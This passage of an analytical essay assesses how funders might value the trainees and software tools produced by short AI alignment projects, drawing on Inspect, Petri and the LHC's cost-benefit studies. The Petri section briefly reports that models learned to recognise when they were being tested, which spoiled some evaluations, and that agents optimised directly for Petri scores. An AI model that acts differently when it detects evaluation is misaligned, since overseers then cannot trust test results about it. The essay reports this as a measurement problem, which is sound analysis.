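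More than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by late 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute later counted over 240. The institute also reports that Apollo Research abandoned its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo mentioned "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes, environments where an AI agent can run code without affecting anything outside.

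This is unusually good evidence of use value, although the Institute was describing its own product. Apollo had already built one framework and would presumably have kept developing it otherwise, so the months it saved are a real saving. We can't assume the same saving for a student who uses Inspect for a weekend project.

The sandboxes also show that the tool had to change as models did. A framework limited to grading answers to questions would have been of little use once researchers wanted to test agents. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May, still lists the software as beta, and the version number suggests more than 200 small releases in about two years. Few twelve-week projects could keep releasing updates at that rate after their participants leave.

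Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says that the London nonprofit now maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of tests built on the framework, and accepts code only from people approved in advance. Others can report problems or list tests they host themselves. Reviewing free contributions takes time, so a popular tool can have more volunteers than its maintainers can handle.

### Petri

Petri came out of the Anthropic fellowship, so it is the closest of the three tools to the output of a short alignment project. An auditor model tests the target model in simulated situations, and another model scores the transcripts for signs of misalignment. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of *Petri* described a first trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions.

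Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it too. Chen and colleagues, whose work came from the same fellowship, used Petri to check whether the training methods found by their AI agents worked outside the benchmarks. They had not selected any method by its Petri score, so this was an independent test.

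They also ran an experiment in which agents spent a week trying to improve the Petri scores of two larger models. Because the agents optimized for those scores, a better score is no longer independent evidence of a safer model. A researcher who reuses an auditing tool as a training target gets something valuable from it but makes the tool less useful for checking the result.

Petri needed major changes soon after its release because models had become better at noticing when they were being tested, which also spoiled the evaluations of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) made the simulations more realistic and added 70 scenarios. Version 3 followed in May with an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Anthropic's *Donating our open-source alignment tool* (2026) announced this version and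 the project's move to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

### How tools lose value

TransformerLens lost value when it could not load new models. Petri could still run on new models, but its results became less trustworthy as the models learned to recognize tests. Users can easily notice the first problem because the code fails or the model is missing from the list of supported models. The second can go unnoticed while the number of users keeps growing, so download and dependence figures may be highest when an evaluation has stopped working.

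Maintenance can prevent much of the loss. Suppose a tool saves its users 1,000 hours in its first year, and the saving shrinks by 30% a year if nobody maintains the tool. Over three years it saves 1,000 + 700 + 490 = 2,190 hours. If 200 hours of maintenance in each of the second and third years kept the saving at 1,000 hours a year, users would gain another 810 hours for 400 hours of work. A funder who supports only new tools would miss this gain. The main difficulty for a short project is that its participants may have no time or money to continue, but other people can take over, as people outside the original team did with TransformerLens and Petri.

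Better tools also replace older ones. Apollo's own framework lost its value to Apollo when Inspect became good enough, though the field was better off. In August 2026, Neuronpedia introduced interp-engine, which it describes as a fast and standardized engine for interpretability, and some TransformerLens users may eventually prefer it. A tool's value should therefore include only what it saves until a successor would have appeared anyway. If a project releases a library six months before someone else releases an equally good one, it deserves credit for six months of savings, even if people keep using it for years.

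Demand can fall quickly. Rosemberg and colleagues counted 4.87 million downloads, or roughly 125,000 a month, of the full version of BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022. In September 2025 it was downloaded only 3,785 times. A burst of downloads early that year inflates the average, but the decline is still steep. Researchers had newer open models to choose from.

A tool can also steer its users toward less useful work. Good libraries made it easy to train and study sparse autoencoders, which was useful as long as the method was promising. After simpler methods had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts, the hours the libraries saved on further studies of that use still counted toward the libraries' use value, although the studies may not have been worth doing. TransformerLens took a long time to add new models, which may have had a similar effect by giving people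 who had learned the library a reason to choose older ones. A funder could partly correct for this by asking users what they would have worked on without the tool, as well as how long it would have taken.

### When AI can rewrite the tool

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, reported that he had used AI to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code into another programming language in 11 days. With its standard settings, the software estimation model COCOMO II estimates that a program of *K* thousand lines takes one person about 2.94 × K^1.1 months, or about 2,950 months (nearly 250 years) for a program of Bun's length.

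The comparison exaggerates the change. COCOMO II covers the design and testing of new software, while Sumner had a working program to translate and could check the new version against it. The 11-day figure also leaves out the cost of running the AI. But even if the true saving is much smaller, replacement cost estimates based on lines of code and human wages are now too high for software that AI can copy from a working example.

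Estimates that multiply replacement cost by the number of users fall in proportion to that cost. If rewriting software became 90% cheaper, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's estimates would fall from $4.15 billion to $415 million and from $8.8 trillion to $880 billion, even if companies relied on the packages as much as before. A tool saves each user the cost of their cheapest alternative, which for some is building a substitute and for others is working more slowly without one.

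Suppose a tool has 100 users, and building a private substitute takes 200 hours. Ten heavy users would lose 500 hours each without the tool, so they would build their own. The other 90 would lose only 20 hours each, so they would go without. The use value is 10 × 200 + 90 × 20 = 3,800 hours, whereas assuming that everyone would build a substitute gives 20,000. If AI cuts the building time by 75%, to 50 hours, the use value falls by only 39%, to 2,300 hours, because the 90 light users would still lose 20 hours each. If building takes 10 hours, all 100 would build their own, and the use value drops to 1,000 hours.

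Tools like Inspect may hold their value better than this example suggests, because private substitutes would not give organizations a shared standard. If every laboratory wrote its own auditing software, each would also have to check that it worked, and outsiders would find it harder to compare the results. Inspect saved Apollo several months of programming, and this part of its value falls most as code becomes easier to produce.

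AI could also make existing tools last longer by reducing the work needed to maintain them. Larson is developing a way for Claude to draft the adapters that TransformerLens needs for new types of models, and hopes eventually to automate the whole job. The library already has tests that compare each adapter's output with the original model's, which maintainers can use to catch mistakes in Claude's drafts.

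## What did particle physics find when it priced its training and software?

To compare all of a project's spillovers with its cost, a funder has to express the value of people and tools in the same unit. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) comes closest to doing this for a research project. It prices the benefits of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) without putting any value on future uses of its discoveries. The LHC is a proton collider at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

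Although a machine that took 15 years to build has little in common with a twelve-week project, its evaluators faced a similar difficulty. They could count the students and software users, but could only guess what the main findings would be worth.

### The account

The analysis adds up the benefits and subtracts the costs:

net value = (training + technology + culture + publications) − (equipment + staff + operation) + existence value.

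Florio and colleagues estimated the amounts in brackets for each year from 1993 to 2025, and beyond 2025 for benefits that would continue, and discounted them at 3% a year. Existence value is what people would pay just to know that the new knowledge exists.

| Benefit | Value | Share of cost it repays | What the value consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | €5.5 billion | 41% | Higher pay over a 40-year career |
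| Technology | €5.4 billion | 39% | Suppliers' extra profits, and costs that software users avoid |
| Existence value | €3.2 billion | 24% | What taxpayers with degrees would pay, judging by a survey of students |
| Culture | €2.1 billion | 16% | Time and travel of visitors and media audiences |
| Publications | €0.28 billion | 2% | Time that other scientists spend writing and reading papers that build on the LHC's |

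The benefits come to €16.4 billion and the costs to €13.5 billion, so the expected net value is €2.9 billion. The euro figure for technology comes from *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2015), a summary by a former director-general of CERN.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Florio and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each of 19 uncertain quantities, such as future costs and the number of software users, a range and a most likely value. The simulation drew a random value for each quantity, calculated the net value, and repeated this 10,000 times. The net value was positive in about 90% of the draws, so there is about a 90% chance that the LHC's benefits exceed its costs if the formulas and ranges are right. Running the simulation does not test whether a formula is wrong or a range is too narrow.

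### How far the discoveries really count for nothing

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it 48 years later, and nobody knows whether it will ever have a practical use. Florio and colleagues assumed that such unpredictable uses do no harm on balance, and set the value of those uses at zero. If that assumption is right, the true net value can only be higher than their estimate. Schopper doubts that it is reasonable to ignore a benefit that could outweigh all the others. His example is the World Wide Web, which was developed at CERN in the days of its previous collider, when nobody could foresee how useful the Web would be.

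However, the account still includes some value for discoveries. To estimate existence value, interviewers asked 1,027 students in four countries whether they would pay 50 cents, €1, €2 or nothing each year for 30 years to support research at the LHC. About 73% said they would pay something. Presumably they valued the discoveries, since the question wasn't about training or software. Without the €3.2 billion of existence value, the benefits are €13.2 billion, slightly less than the cost.

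The account also leaves out the pay of the LHC's own scientists, who number around 10,000 at any one time. Florio and colleagues assumed that a paper is worth at least what it costs in scientists' time, so the value of the LHC's own papers cancels out their authors' pay. The 2% for publications covers only later papers by outsiders, along with citations and downloads. If the scientists cost an average of €50,000 a year each, their pay would be €500 million a year, and six years of it would exceed the whole expected net value. The result therefore depends on whether the papers are worth what they cost, which is close to the question that setting discoveries at zero was meant to avoid. Schopper objects that the value of a scientific result is unrelated to the hours or salaries that went into it.

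### A salary premium without a comparison group

About 36,800 early-career researchers (19,400 students and 17,400 postdocs) will have worked at the LHC by 2025. The €5.5 billion for training comes to about €150,000 per researcher.

Florio and colleagues acknowledged that the ideal method was to compare former LHC students with similar people who had trained elsewhere. Most of the students had arrived after 2008, so it was too early to observe their careers. Instead, the team surveyed 384 current and former LHC researchers and asked how much the experience had raised their pay or would raise it. Those who already had jobs put the premium at 9.3% on average. The team added 2.5 percentage points because 14% of the former students had moved to better-paid jobs in industry and other sectors, for a total of 11.8%. Multiplying 14% by the pay gap of 13% to 18% between these sectors and research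 gives 1.8 to 2.5 points, so the addition is at the top of the range.

People who win a place at the LHC are probably unusually able, and most would have earned good salaries anyway. The survey relied on respondents to allow for this by estimating what they would have earned without the LHC. Current students expected almost the same salary premium as former students reported. Florio and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups know the job market, but it could also mean that they share a belief about how CERN affects careers. The team then applied the premium to American salaries, although the respondents came from 52 countries and many will probably earn less.

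The simulation hardly tests any of this. It varied the number of researchers by up to 15% in either direction, but the premium only between 11.3% and 12.3%. The LHC's expected net value is negative if the true premium is below about 5.6%, which is far below the simulated range. The reported 90% therefore doesn't account for the doubt about the premium, the most doubtful number in the largest benefit.

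### ROOT and GEANT4

About 38% of the technology benefit consists of extra profits for CERN's suppliers. The other 62%, about €3.3 billion, comes from two free software packages, ROOT and GEANT4. ROOT analyzes data and has many users in finance. GEANT4 simulates how particles pass through matter, and medical researchers use it to study radiation damage.

Florio and colleagues valued ROOT at the license fees its users avoid. They started with 25,000 users outside physics in 2013, forecast 55,000 by 2025, and assumed that each saves €1,000 to €2,000 a year. If 55,000 people save €1,500 a year for eight and a half years, the average of the team's assumed range, the total is about €0.7 billion. The alternatives they priced ranged from the language R, which is free, to software costing €17,000 a year, but the assumed savings don't include zero for users who could have switched to R. If half the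 users would have been equally happy with R, ROOT would be worth half as much.

GEANT4 is worth more than ROOT. The team estimated the cost that about 50 research centers, space agencies and companies avoid by not having to develop a similar tool, and arrived at a mean of €2.8 billion. This one program thus appears to be worth almost as much as the net value of the entire collider. The net value is discounted, and the paper doesn't state whether the €2.8 billion is too. But subtracting ROOT's €0.7 billion from the discounted software total leaves about €2.6 billion, so GEANT4's value is close to the collider's net value either way.

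The €2.8 billion figure is hard to reconstruct. GEANT4 had cost about €35 million to develop by 2013, and CERN had paid half of that. According to the paper, the 12 centers that contributed nothing each avoid the full €35 million cost, while the 38 that helped to write the code each avoid only as much as they contributed, about €0.46 million. The total is roughly €440 million. If each contributor instead avoids the full cost minus its contribution, the total is about €1.7 billion, and further development up to 2025 might account for the rest. With €440 million in place of €2.8 billion, the LHC's expected net value would fall to about €0.7 billion.

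Either version assumes that dozens of organizations would each have written their own GEANT4. The 38 contributors had already shown that they preferred to share the work, and without CERN they would more likely have built one program together or done without. If they had built one for €35 million and given it to everyone else, GEANT4's value would fall by almost 99%, and the collider's net value would fall to about €0.3 billion. Here again, replacement cost differs from use value, and the difference affects whether a €13.5 billion project looks worthwhile. However, the estimate leaves out the many hospitals that use GEANT4, which could also have real savings.

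A net value of a few hundred million euros would be too small to rely on, because the allocation of overheads can shift the total by much more. Florio and colleagues counted only 10% of CERN's central administration and support staff as an LHC cost, reasoning that CERN would have paid for the rest anyway. They found that the net value stays positive until the share reaches 75%. Schopper thinks the uncertainty in overheads is about as large as the net value. He adds that the LHC reused the tunnel of CERN's previous collider, and that governments might never have approved the project without that tunnel. He finds the estimates for individual benefits more informative than the total.

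### What the analysis of the upgrade changed

CERN is now upgrading the LHC to produce many more collisions. Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues (2022), again including Florio, applied the same method to the upgrade in *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center*. The invitation to do this work came from CERN's own planning study for future colliders, according to CERN Courier's *LHC upgrade brings benefits beyond physics* (2018).

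The main improvement is an explicit counterfactual. Bastianin and colleagues calculated every benefit twice, once with the upgrade and once assuming the LHC runs without it until 2031. The amounts below are in millions of Swiss francs, discounted to 2016.

| | With the upgrade | Without it | Added by the upgrade | Share that would occur anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,379 | 6,302 | 2,077 | 75% |
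| Software | 6,029 | 5,591 | 438 | 93% |
| Suppliers' profits | 4,158 | 2,653 | 1,505 | 64% |
| Culture | 3,319 | 3,028 | 291 | 91% |
| Existence value | 3,110 | 2,557 | 553 | 82% |
| Publications | 613 | 322 | 290 | 53% |
| All benefits | 25,608 | 20,453 | 5,155 | 80% |
| Cost | 22,292 | 19,356 | 2,936 | 87% |

Software makes up 24% of the collider's benefits with the upgrade but only 9% of the benefits the upgrade adds, because people will go on using ROOT and GEANT4 whether or not CERN upgrades the collider. Crediting the upgrade with all the software would overstate this benefit almost fourteenfold. More of the training benefit depends on the upgrade, and training becomes the largest benefit, at 40% of what the upgrade adds. For each franc the upgrade costs, society gains about 1.8 francs.

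The counterfactual used to value training still favors the upgrade. Bastianin and colleagues expect that without it, young researchers would work in other CERN programs or at other facilities, such as a collider that Chinese physicists have proposed. If that experience raised their pay just as much, little of the 2.1 billion francs could be attributed to the upgrade. Similarly, applicants whom MATS turns down can go to another mentorship program.

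The premium is still 11.8%, but now applies over 42 years, so the last group of trainees would benefit until 2080. According to CERN Courier, surveys of students, former students and more than 330 team leaders confirm the premium. The surveys gathered more opinions than before, but there is still no comparison group. The number of trainees is also hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis, which counted 36,800 by 2025. The new analysis counts only 20,770 in the scenario without the upgrade, even though that scenario runs longer.

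The new simulation also breaks the rule of leaving out what nobody can predict. The upgrade will require new software, and since Bastianin and colleagues could not estimate its value, they represented it as a multiple of ROOT's. They drew the multiple from a triangular distribution that runs from 1 to 45 and peaks at 2. On average, then, software that nobody has written yet is valued at 16 times as much as ROOT, since (1 + 2 + 45)/3 = 16. The simulation put the chance that benefits exceed costs at 94%, and that figure must depend partly on this guess.

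### What alignment funders can use

A funder can borrow the basic test by asking whether a project's spillovers would repay its cost even if its finding were useless. If the spillovers are worth 60% of the cost, the funder has to believe the finding is worth at least the other 40%. The funder can then see how much of the case for the project depends on the finding without pricing it exactly.

Evaluations of short alignment projects, however, have to count researchers' pay as a cost. Florio and colleagues removed scientists' salaries from CERN's costs, but CERN spends billions on tunnels and magnets, so they still had a large cost to justify. A short alignment project spends most of its money on salaries and computing. If its evaluators assumed that the resulting paper was worth the researchers' pay, they would remove much of the cost and make almost any project look worthwhile.

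Valuing the finding at zero is also less cautious in alignment than in physics, because an alignment finding can have negative value. It can make AI systems more capable or easier to sell, or lead other researchers to spend a year on a method that doesn't work. The funder needs to consider that risk separately.

The 40-year horizon is harder to transfer. At a discount rate of 3%, a flat premium that lasts five years is worth about a fifth of one that lasts 40:

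(1 − 1.03⁻⁵)/(1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰) ≈ 0.20.

On that basis, the LHC's training benefit would fall from €5.5 billion to €1.1 billion, and its net value to about −€1.5 billion. Salaries usually rise with experience, so the first five years would probably be worth even less than a fifth of the full benefit. The premium would have to last 13 or 14 years for the collider to break even. If the premium halved every ten years, as the pay advantage of STEM jobs did in Deming and Noray's data, the training would be worth about €2.4 billion and the collider would not quite break even.

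Alignment skills may lose their value faster than that, and many people in the field expect AI to change research well before 2065. The choice of horizon matters less at a high discount rate. At the 20% a year that CAIS uses, the first five years account for 67% of the total value over 40 years.

The salary premium is the part of the method that fits alignment worst. Suppose an engineer leaves a $300,000 job building AI products, completes a mentorship program, and takes a $150,000 job at a safety nonprofit. Under the LHC method, this would count as a loss of $150,000 a year. If a fellow left alignment research for the product job, that would count as a gain of the same size. The LHC analysis includes gains of this kind, adding 2.5 points to the premium because some students left research for better pay. Those points account for about a fifth of the training benefit, or more than €1 billion.

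CERN Courier suggests that CERN invest more in helping young researchers enter the international job market, since training is the largest benefit. This may be reasonable for CERN, whose member governments care about their economies as well as physics. A mentorship program that followed the same advice would try to place its fellows with the highest-paying employers, whatever the work.

A raise can also benefit only the person who gets it. Bastianin and colleagues note that time at CERN teaches people skills and also signals their value to future employers. That signal, like the résumés and references of MATS alumni, may only change who gets the job.

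Payroll or tax records can at least confirm salaries, and an employer who pays more for someone presumably expects better work. Alignment funders could compare pay among people who do similar jobs within the field as a rough check on whether alumni have learned something. To measure the benefit itself, they would need to count extra alignment research instead of extra pay.

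## How would a funder estimate the spillovers of one project?

A funder can do a small version of CERN's calculation for a single project by counting extra alignment research instead of extra pay. For example, an invented project might cost $200,000, last a few months, train four people and produce one software tool. These numbers are illustrative, though some come from real programs.

Arb judged that 8 of the 101 camp alumni it tracked had plausibly changed course. At that rate the project adds 4 × 8/101 = 0.32 researchers. Suppose an added researcher stays for five years. At the 20% discount rate that CAIS uses, those years count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36. Newcomers probably achieve less than established researchers, so a quality weight of 0.5 halves this. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the Arb study, estimate that a year of an AI safety researcher's work costs about $80,000,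 based on the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The people are then worth

4 × 8/101 × 3.36 × 0.5 × $80,000 ≈ $43,000.

If everyone who first published after their camp counts as added (20.8%), the figure is $112,000.

For the tool, suppose that 50 people each save 20 hours in the first year, that an hour is worth $60, and that there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have produced a substitute. If the tool's usefulness halves every year, its lifetime value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times its value in the first year:

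50 × 20 × $60 × 0.3 × 2 = $36,000.

Discounting the later hours at 20% as well would lower the 2 to 1.67 and the tool's value to $30,000.

Together, the spillovers are worth about $79,000 at the lower rate and $148,000 at the higher rate, or 39% to 74% of the project's cost. For the project to pay for itself, the finding would have to be worth at least $121,000 at the lower rate or $52,000 at the higher rate.

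The $43,000 is an average that almost no single project would produce. If each trainee independently has a 7.9% chance of being an added researcher, 72% of such projects add no researchers. The rest add at least one, each worth $134,000.

The estimate also leaves out a benefit and a cost of similar size. The benefit is time saved, which a MATS representative described as a large part of that program's impact in a comment on Holton and Yagudin's report. If two of the four trainees would have entered the field anyway and the project brings them in three months sooner, it adds half a research year, worth $20,000. But the trainees also take up a mentor's time. If the mentor counts as ten average scientists, the weight CAIS gives a professor, and spends 60 hours on the project, the field loses the equivalent of 600 hours of an average scientist's time, or 0.3 of a research year, worth $24,000.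 Mentors can gain too, since several, including Nanda, credit MATS with helping them learn to lead research.

### Which guesses matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were, starting from the total of $79,000.

| Input | In the estimate | Low case | Total | High case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trainees added | 7.9% | 1.6% | $45,000 | 20.8% | $148,000 |
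| Years in the field | 5 | 2 | $59,000 | 10 | $93,000 |
| Quality weight | 0.5 | 0.1 | $45,000 | 1 | $121,000 |
| Value of a full-quality research year | $80,000 | $60,000 | $68,000 | $200,000 | $143,000 |
| Users of the tool | 50 | 5 | $46,000 | 500 | $403,000 |
| Hours saved per user in the first year | 20 | 5 | $52,000 | 40 | $115,000 |
| Value of an hour | $60 | $30 | $61,000 | $150 | $133,000 |
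| Chance that no substitute appears | 30% | 10% | $55,000 | 80% | $139,000 |
| Usefulness lost each year | 50% | 100% | $61,000 | 30% | $103,000 |

The low and high shares are Arb's lowest and highest figures. CAIS gives an engineer a quality weight of 0.1. The values for a research year follow the salaries Holton and Yagudin report, which range from $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to the lower end of base pay at private organizations. The highest hourly value is the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, and the other ranges are guesses.

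The number of users matters most and is the only input that can lift the total above $200,000 by itself. It also varies widely across projects. If one tool in ten attracts 500 users and the other nine attract none, the average is 50 users, but most projects get nothing from their tools. A need shared by 500 researchers is also more likely to attract another developer. If that lowers the chance that there is no substitute to 10%, the popular tool is worth $120,000 instead of $360,000, and the total is $163,000.

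Among the inputs for people, the share added matters most. With the tool at $36,000, the spillovers would repay the whole cost only if the project added at least 30% of its trainees, or 1.2 of the four. A funder with only a few hours for the estimate should therefore spend them asking who would use the tool and what the trainees would otherwise do. The discount rate matters much less, since the total rises only to $99,000 at a rate of zero and falls to $71,000 at 30%.

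### Who pays the later salaries

The $43,000 estimate for people leaves out what someone has to pay an added researcher for five years.

If the funder who paid for the training also pays the salary, only the value of a research year above the salary counts as a gain. In the invented project, the quality weight makes a newcomer's year worth $40,000 and the salary is $80,000, so a sensible funder would decline to pay it. If nobody else paid it either, the trained people would add nothing to the estimate, and the spillovers would fall to the tool's $36,000. To restore the original $43,000, a newcomer's year would have to be worth $120,000, which is $40,000 more than the salary.

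Holton and Yagudin make this distinction in their report on AI Safety Camp. If a new researcher finds money from government or industry, they write, the original funder gets the later research essentially for "free". If the original funder keeps paying, it has to choose between supporting new researchers and funding more projects by established ones. They add that training researchers won't advance the field if its bottleneck is money. Holton still guessed that adding researchers would be worth more than giving established ones more money, partly because newcomers can attract outside support.

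The report originally compared a new researcher's project with the next most valuable one. A commenter pointed out that the new project displaces the least valuable project that would otherwise be funded, and Holton agreed. Suppose a funder can afford six projects, worth $200,000, $170,000, $150,000, $130,000, $110,000 and $90,000, and a new researcher proposes one worth $160,000. The funder drops the $90,000 project and gains $70,000. Comparing the new project with the next most valuable one, at $150,000, would have put the gain at only $10,000.

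Other people's money can also have an opportunity cost, because it could have done good elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell faced this problem with health programs that governments partly pay for. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the options for handling it with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250.

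- Counting everyone's costs equally gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life.
- Discounting the government's costs by half gives $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 per life.
- Counting only the charity's costs and subtracting the lives the government would have saved gives $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 per life.

GiveWell chose the third method, which it thought came closest to the charity's true effect. With this method, one deworming charity looked twice as cost-effective as when all costs counted equally, because governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs and would probably have used most of those resources less effectively. A malaria charity looked 20% less cost-effective because it sometimes displaced other donors. GiveWell admits that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis.

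By the same method, a funder should subtract from the value of each later research year whatever the salary money would otherwise have achieved for alignment. If an AI company hires a trainee for safety work with money it would have spent on a product, there is nothing to subtract, and the full $40,000 a year counts, leaving aside any harm from helping the company. Another alignment charity would probably have paid a different researcher. If that researcher's year was worth $80,000, the field loses $40,000 a year from the switch, just as it would if the original funder had paid. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* applies this reasoning to donors in general, arguing that persuading a foundation to move money away from something useless can do as much good as improving the choices of a donor who already gives well.

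Many alumni have relied on money from within the field. According to the MATS representative, 63% of past participants had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers right after the program, and 85% of those had received it, so about 54% went straight from one grant to another. If outside employers paid for half of the research years in the invented project and the other half only broke even, the trained researchers would add $21,000 in value and the spillovers would be worth $57,000.

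The MATS representative objected to comparing the cost of a new researcher with the salary of an established one, because the field can't have established researchers without first training them. The representative thinks mentorship limits the field more than money does. But if mentors are scarce, a project that trains four people who would have been trained anyway uses mentor time that could have gone elsewhere, and its budget doesn't show that loss.

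### "At least it trained people"

Since nearly every project trains someone, pointing to the trainees would excuse nearly any failure.

Physicists have argued for decades about using by-products to justify a research program. When a reader of *Physics Today* credited particle physics with jobs and inventions, Waymouth (2012), in *Low-energy tools underlie high-energy physics*, replied that all research programs produce unexpected by-products. He considered this a good reason for the public to support science, but not a reason to prefer one program to another, because nobody can predict the by-products. He noted that NASA's need for light computers sped up the development of microprocessors, so one could credit the space program with every smartphone and washing machine.

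Orzel (2010), in *Bell Labs vs. the LHC*, thought that anyone who wanted another invention like the Web would do better to split the Large Hadron Collider's $10 billion among a thousand computing and neuroscience laboratories. Even *The role of spin-offs*, in the particle physics magazine *Symmetry*, calls spin-offs "merely a consequence and never a justification" for basic research. 4gravitons' *The Temptation of Spinoffs* (2023) points out that a list of spin-offs doesn't explain why anyone should pay for this project "when we could do that".

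Waymouth's argument applies fully to lucky inventions but only partly to training. A funder knows in advance that a project will train four people, and can estimate how many of them the project will add to the field. Spillovers can therefore help a funder choose between projects, as long as the funder counts only the difference in spillovers between them.

Suppose a second project also costs $200,000. It trains one person and leaves no tool, but its finding should last longer. Its only spillover is the trainee, worth about $11,000 on average, compared with $79,000 in spillovers from the first project. The second project is the better choice if its finding is worth more than $68,000 above the first project's.

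Durability alone could cause that. If both findings are worth $40,000 in their first year and the discount rate is 20%, the first is worth $40,000/(1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ $67,000 in total if it loses half its value each year. The second is worth $40,000/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ $143,000 if it loses only 10% a year. The $76,000 gap is larger than the combined value of three extra trainees and a tool.

The first project compares less well with a course that only trains people. Such a course could spend the same $200,000 on 40 places at $5,000 each and produce neither a finding nor a tool. If it also added 7.9% of its participants to the field, they would be worth $426,000, more than five times the first project's spillovers. It would match those spillovers by adding only 1.5%, or one participant in 68. The first project spends $50,000 per trainee, close to the $53,000 that Holton and Yagudin give as the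 annualized average for grants that let people retrain for AI safety on their own.

These comparisons probably favor the course too much. The 7.9% comes from a camp where participants carry out projects, and a full-time project with an experienced mentor may well add a larger share of its trainees than a course or a part-time camp. But if the course adds 7.9%, the first project would have to add 73% of its trainees, or about three of the four, to match it.

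### Can people learn research without doing it?

Defenders of project-based training reply that a course can't replace a project, because people learn research only by doing it. The MATS representative wrote that producing a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, in which a mentor passes on knowledge that is hard to put into words. The organizers of AI Safety Camp likewise want newcomers to "learn by doing" on a concrete project. If they are right, a course might teach 40 people to talk about research without producing any new researchers.

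The best evidence for this view comes from a program at the NIH in Maryland. In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2019), Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness followed 3,075 men who had finished medical school and applied to do supervised research there between 1965 and 1975. Many had little interest in research, but the program counted as military service and so was a way to avoid being sent to Vietnam. All had passed an initial screen and been interviewed, and 1,929 entered the program while 1,146 did not, according to NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019). Oral histories suggest that the final choice depended more on chance in the interview than on talent for research.

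After adjusting for differences in the applicants' records, Azoulay and colleagues found that participants were twice as likely as rejected applicants to take a research-focused position after their training. Participants also published more, won more grants and later trained more successful researchers. Many of the rejected men received training elsewhere, so this comparison is more demanding than one with people who had no training.

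However, the program lasted two to three years, and the NIH also held evening courses in basic science that could rival a major university's, so the program's effect doesn't come from projects alone. One of the program's Nobel laureates thought it important that participants chose their own problems rather than acting as "servants" in a supervisor's research. In short alignment projects, a mentor often chooses the topic.

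Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) found evidence against short courses in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*. They followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences for two years, 48 of whom had attended a boot camp or summer program lasting two days to eight weeks. Experts scored the students' research writing without knowing who had written it. In 115 comparisons of skills, publications and sense of belonging, the students who had attended did no better. Before correction for the number of comparisons, two to four differences reached the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, and all of them favored students who had not attended.

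Feldon and colleagues think earlier studies reported success because they relied on what participants said about themselves. People tend to mistake an intense experience for an effective one. Alumni surveys from any short program, including project-based ones, may overstate its benefits for the same reason.

Karen Word, whose group runs two-day courses in programming and data skills, defended short courses in *When Do Workshops Work* (2017). She accepted that people learn more when teaching is spread over time, but noted that the 48 students had attended programs with different aims, so averaging their results could have hidden a benefit specific to one kind of program. All the students were also about to spend years in doctoral programs that might teach the same skills. A course could make no visible difference to them and still help someone who would otherwise receive no training. In her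 group's survey of 530 former participants, 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible, but Feldon and colleagues distrust this kind of self-report.

Neither study settles what twelve weeks of research can do, because twelve weeks is closer to an eight-week summer program than to two years at the NIH. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compares a two-year program with a one-year version. Students in the longer program had higher ratings of their research skills and more publications, but were not significantly more likely to enroll in graduate school. A shorter program may therefore bring about as many people into research but teach them less, though extending that finding from one year to three months would require more evidence.

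Even if people do learn research only by doing it, training them doesn't justify a badly chosen project. The funder could instead support another real project with the same four trainees and a better question. They would learn about as much from it, so the choice depends only on the projects' findings and tools. The camp also lets people learn on real projects for much less than $50,000 each. Judged only as training, the invented project costs about $630,000 per added researcher, more than ten times the top of Arb's range for the camp.

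The reply does justify some failures. A funder can't know in advance which finding will last, and trainees may learn as much from disproving a reasonable idea as from a success. The funder should judge the choice of question by what the team knew at the start.

### What to record before the project starts

A spillover is more convincing if the team predicted it before knowing how the finding would turn out. The funder could attach a page of predictions to the grant agreement, each with a result that would show it was wrong. For the invented project, the page might look like this.

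| Output | Prediction | Comparison | Dates | Result that would show no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added researchers | The project raises each trainee's chance of doing alignment research by 8 percentage points | The four finalists the mentor ranked just below the trainees | 12 and 24 months after the end | No trainee does alignment research, or as many finalists as trainees do |
| Working habits | Trainees' research plans improve more than the finalists' | The same four finalists | Before the start and 12 months after the end | Reviewers who don't know who wrote the plans see no greater improvement |
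| Tool | 50 people outside the team use it in the first year and save 20 hours each | The best tool available at the start | 6, 12 and 24 months after release | Fewer than 10 outside users after a year, or an equally good substitute within six months |

The funder should also ask each trainee what they would do without the project, and record the answer. The best time to ask is after admission but before the work starts, when trainees no longer have a reason to impress anyone and later success can't yet distort their memory. The funder should not later count anyone who already had an alignment job offer at that point as a researcher the project added.

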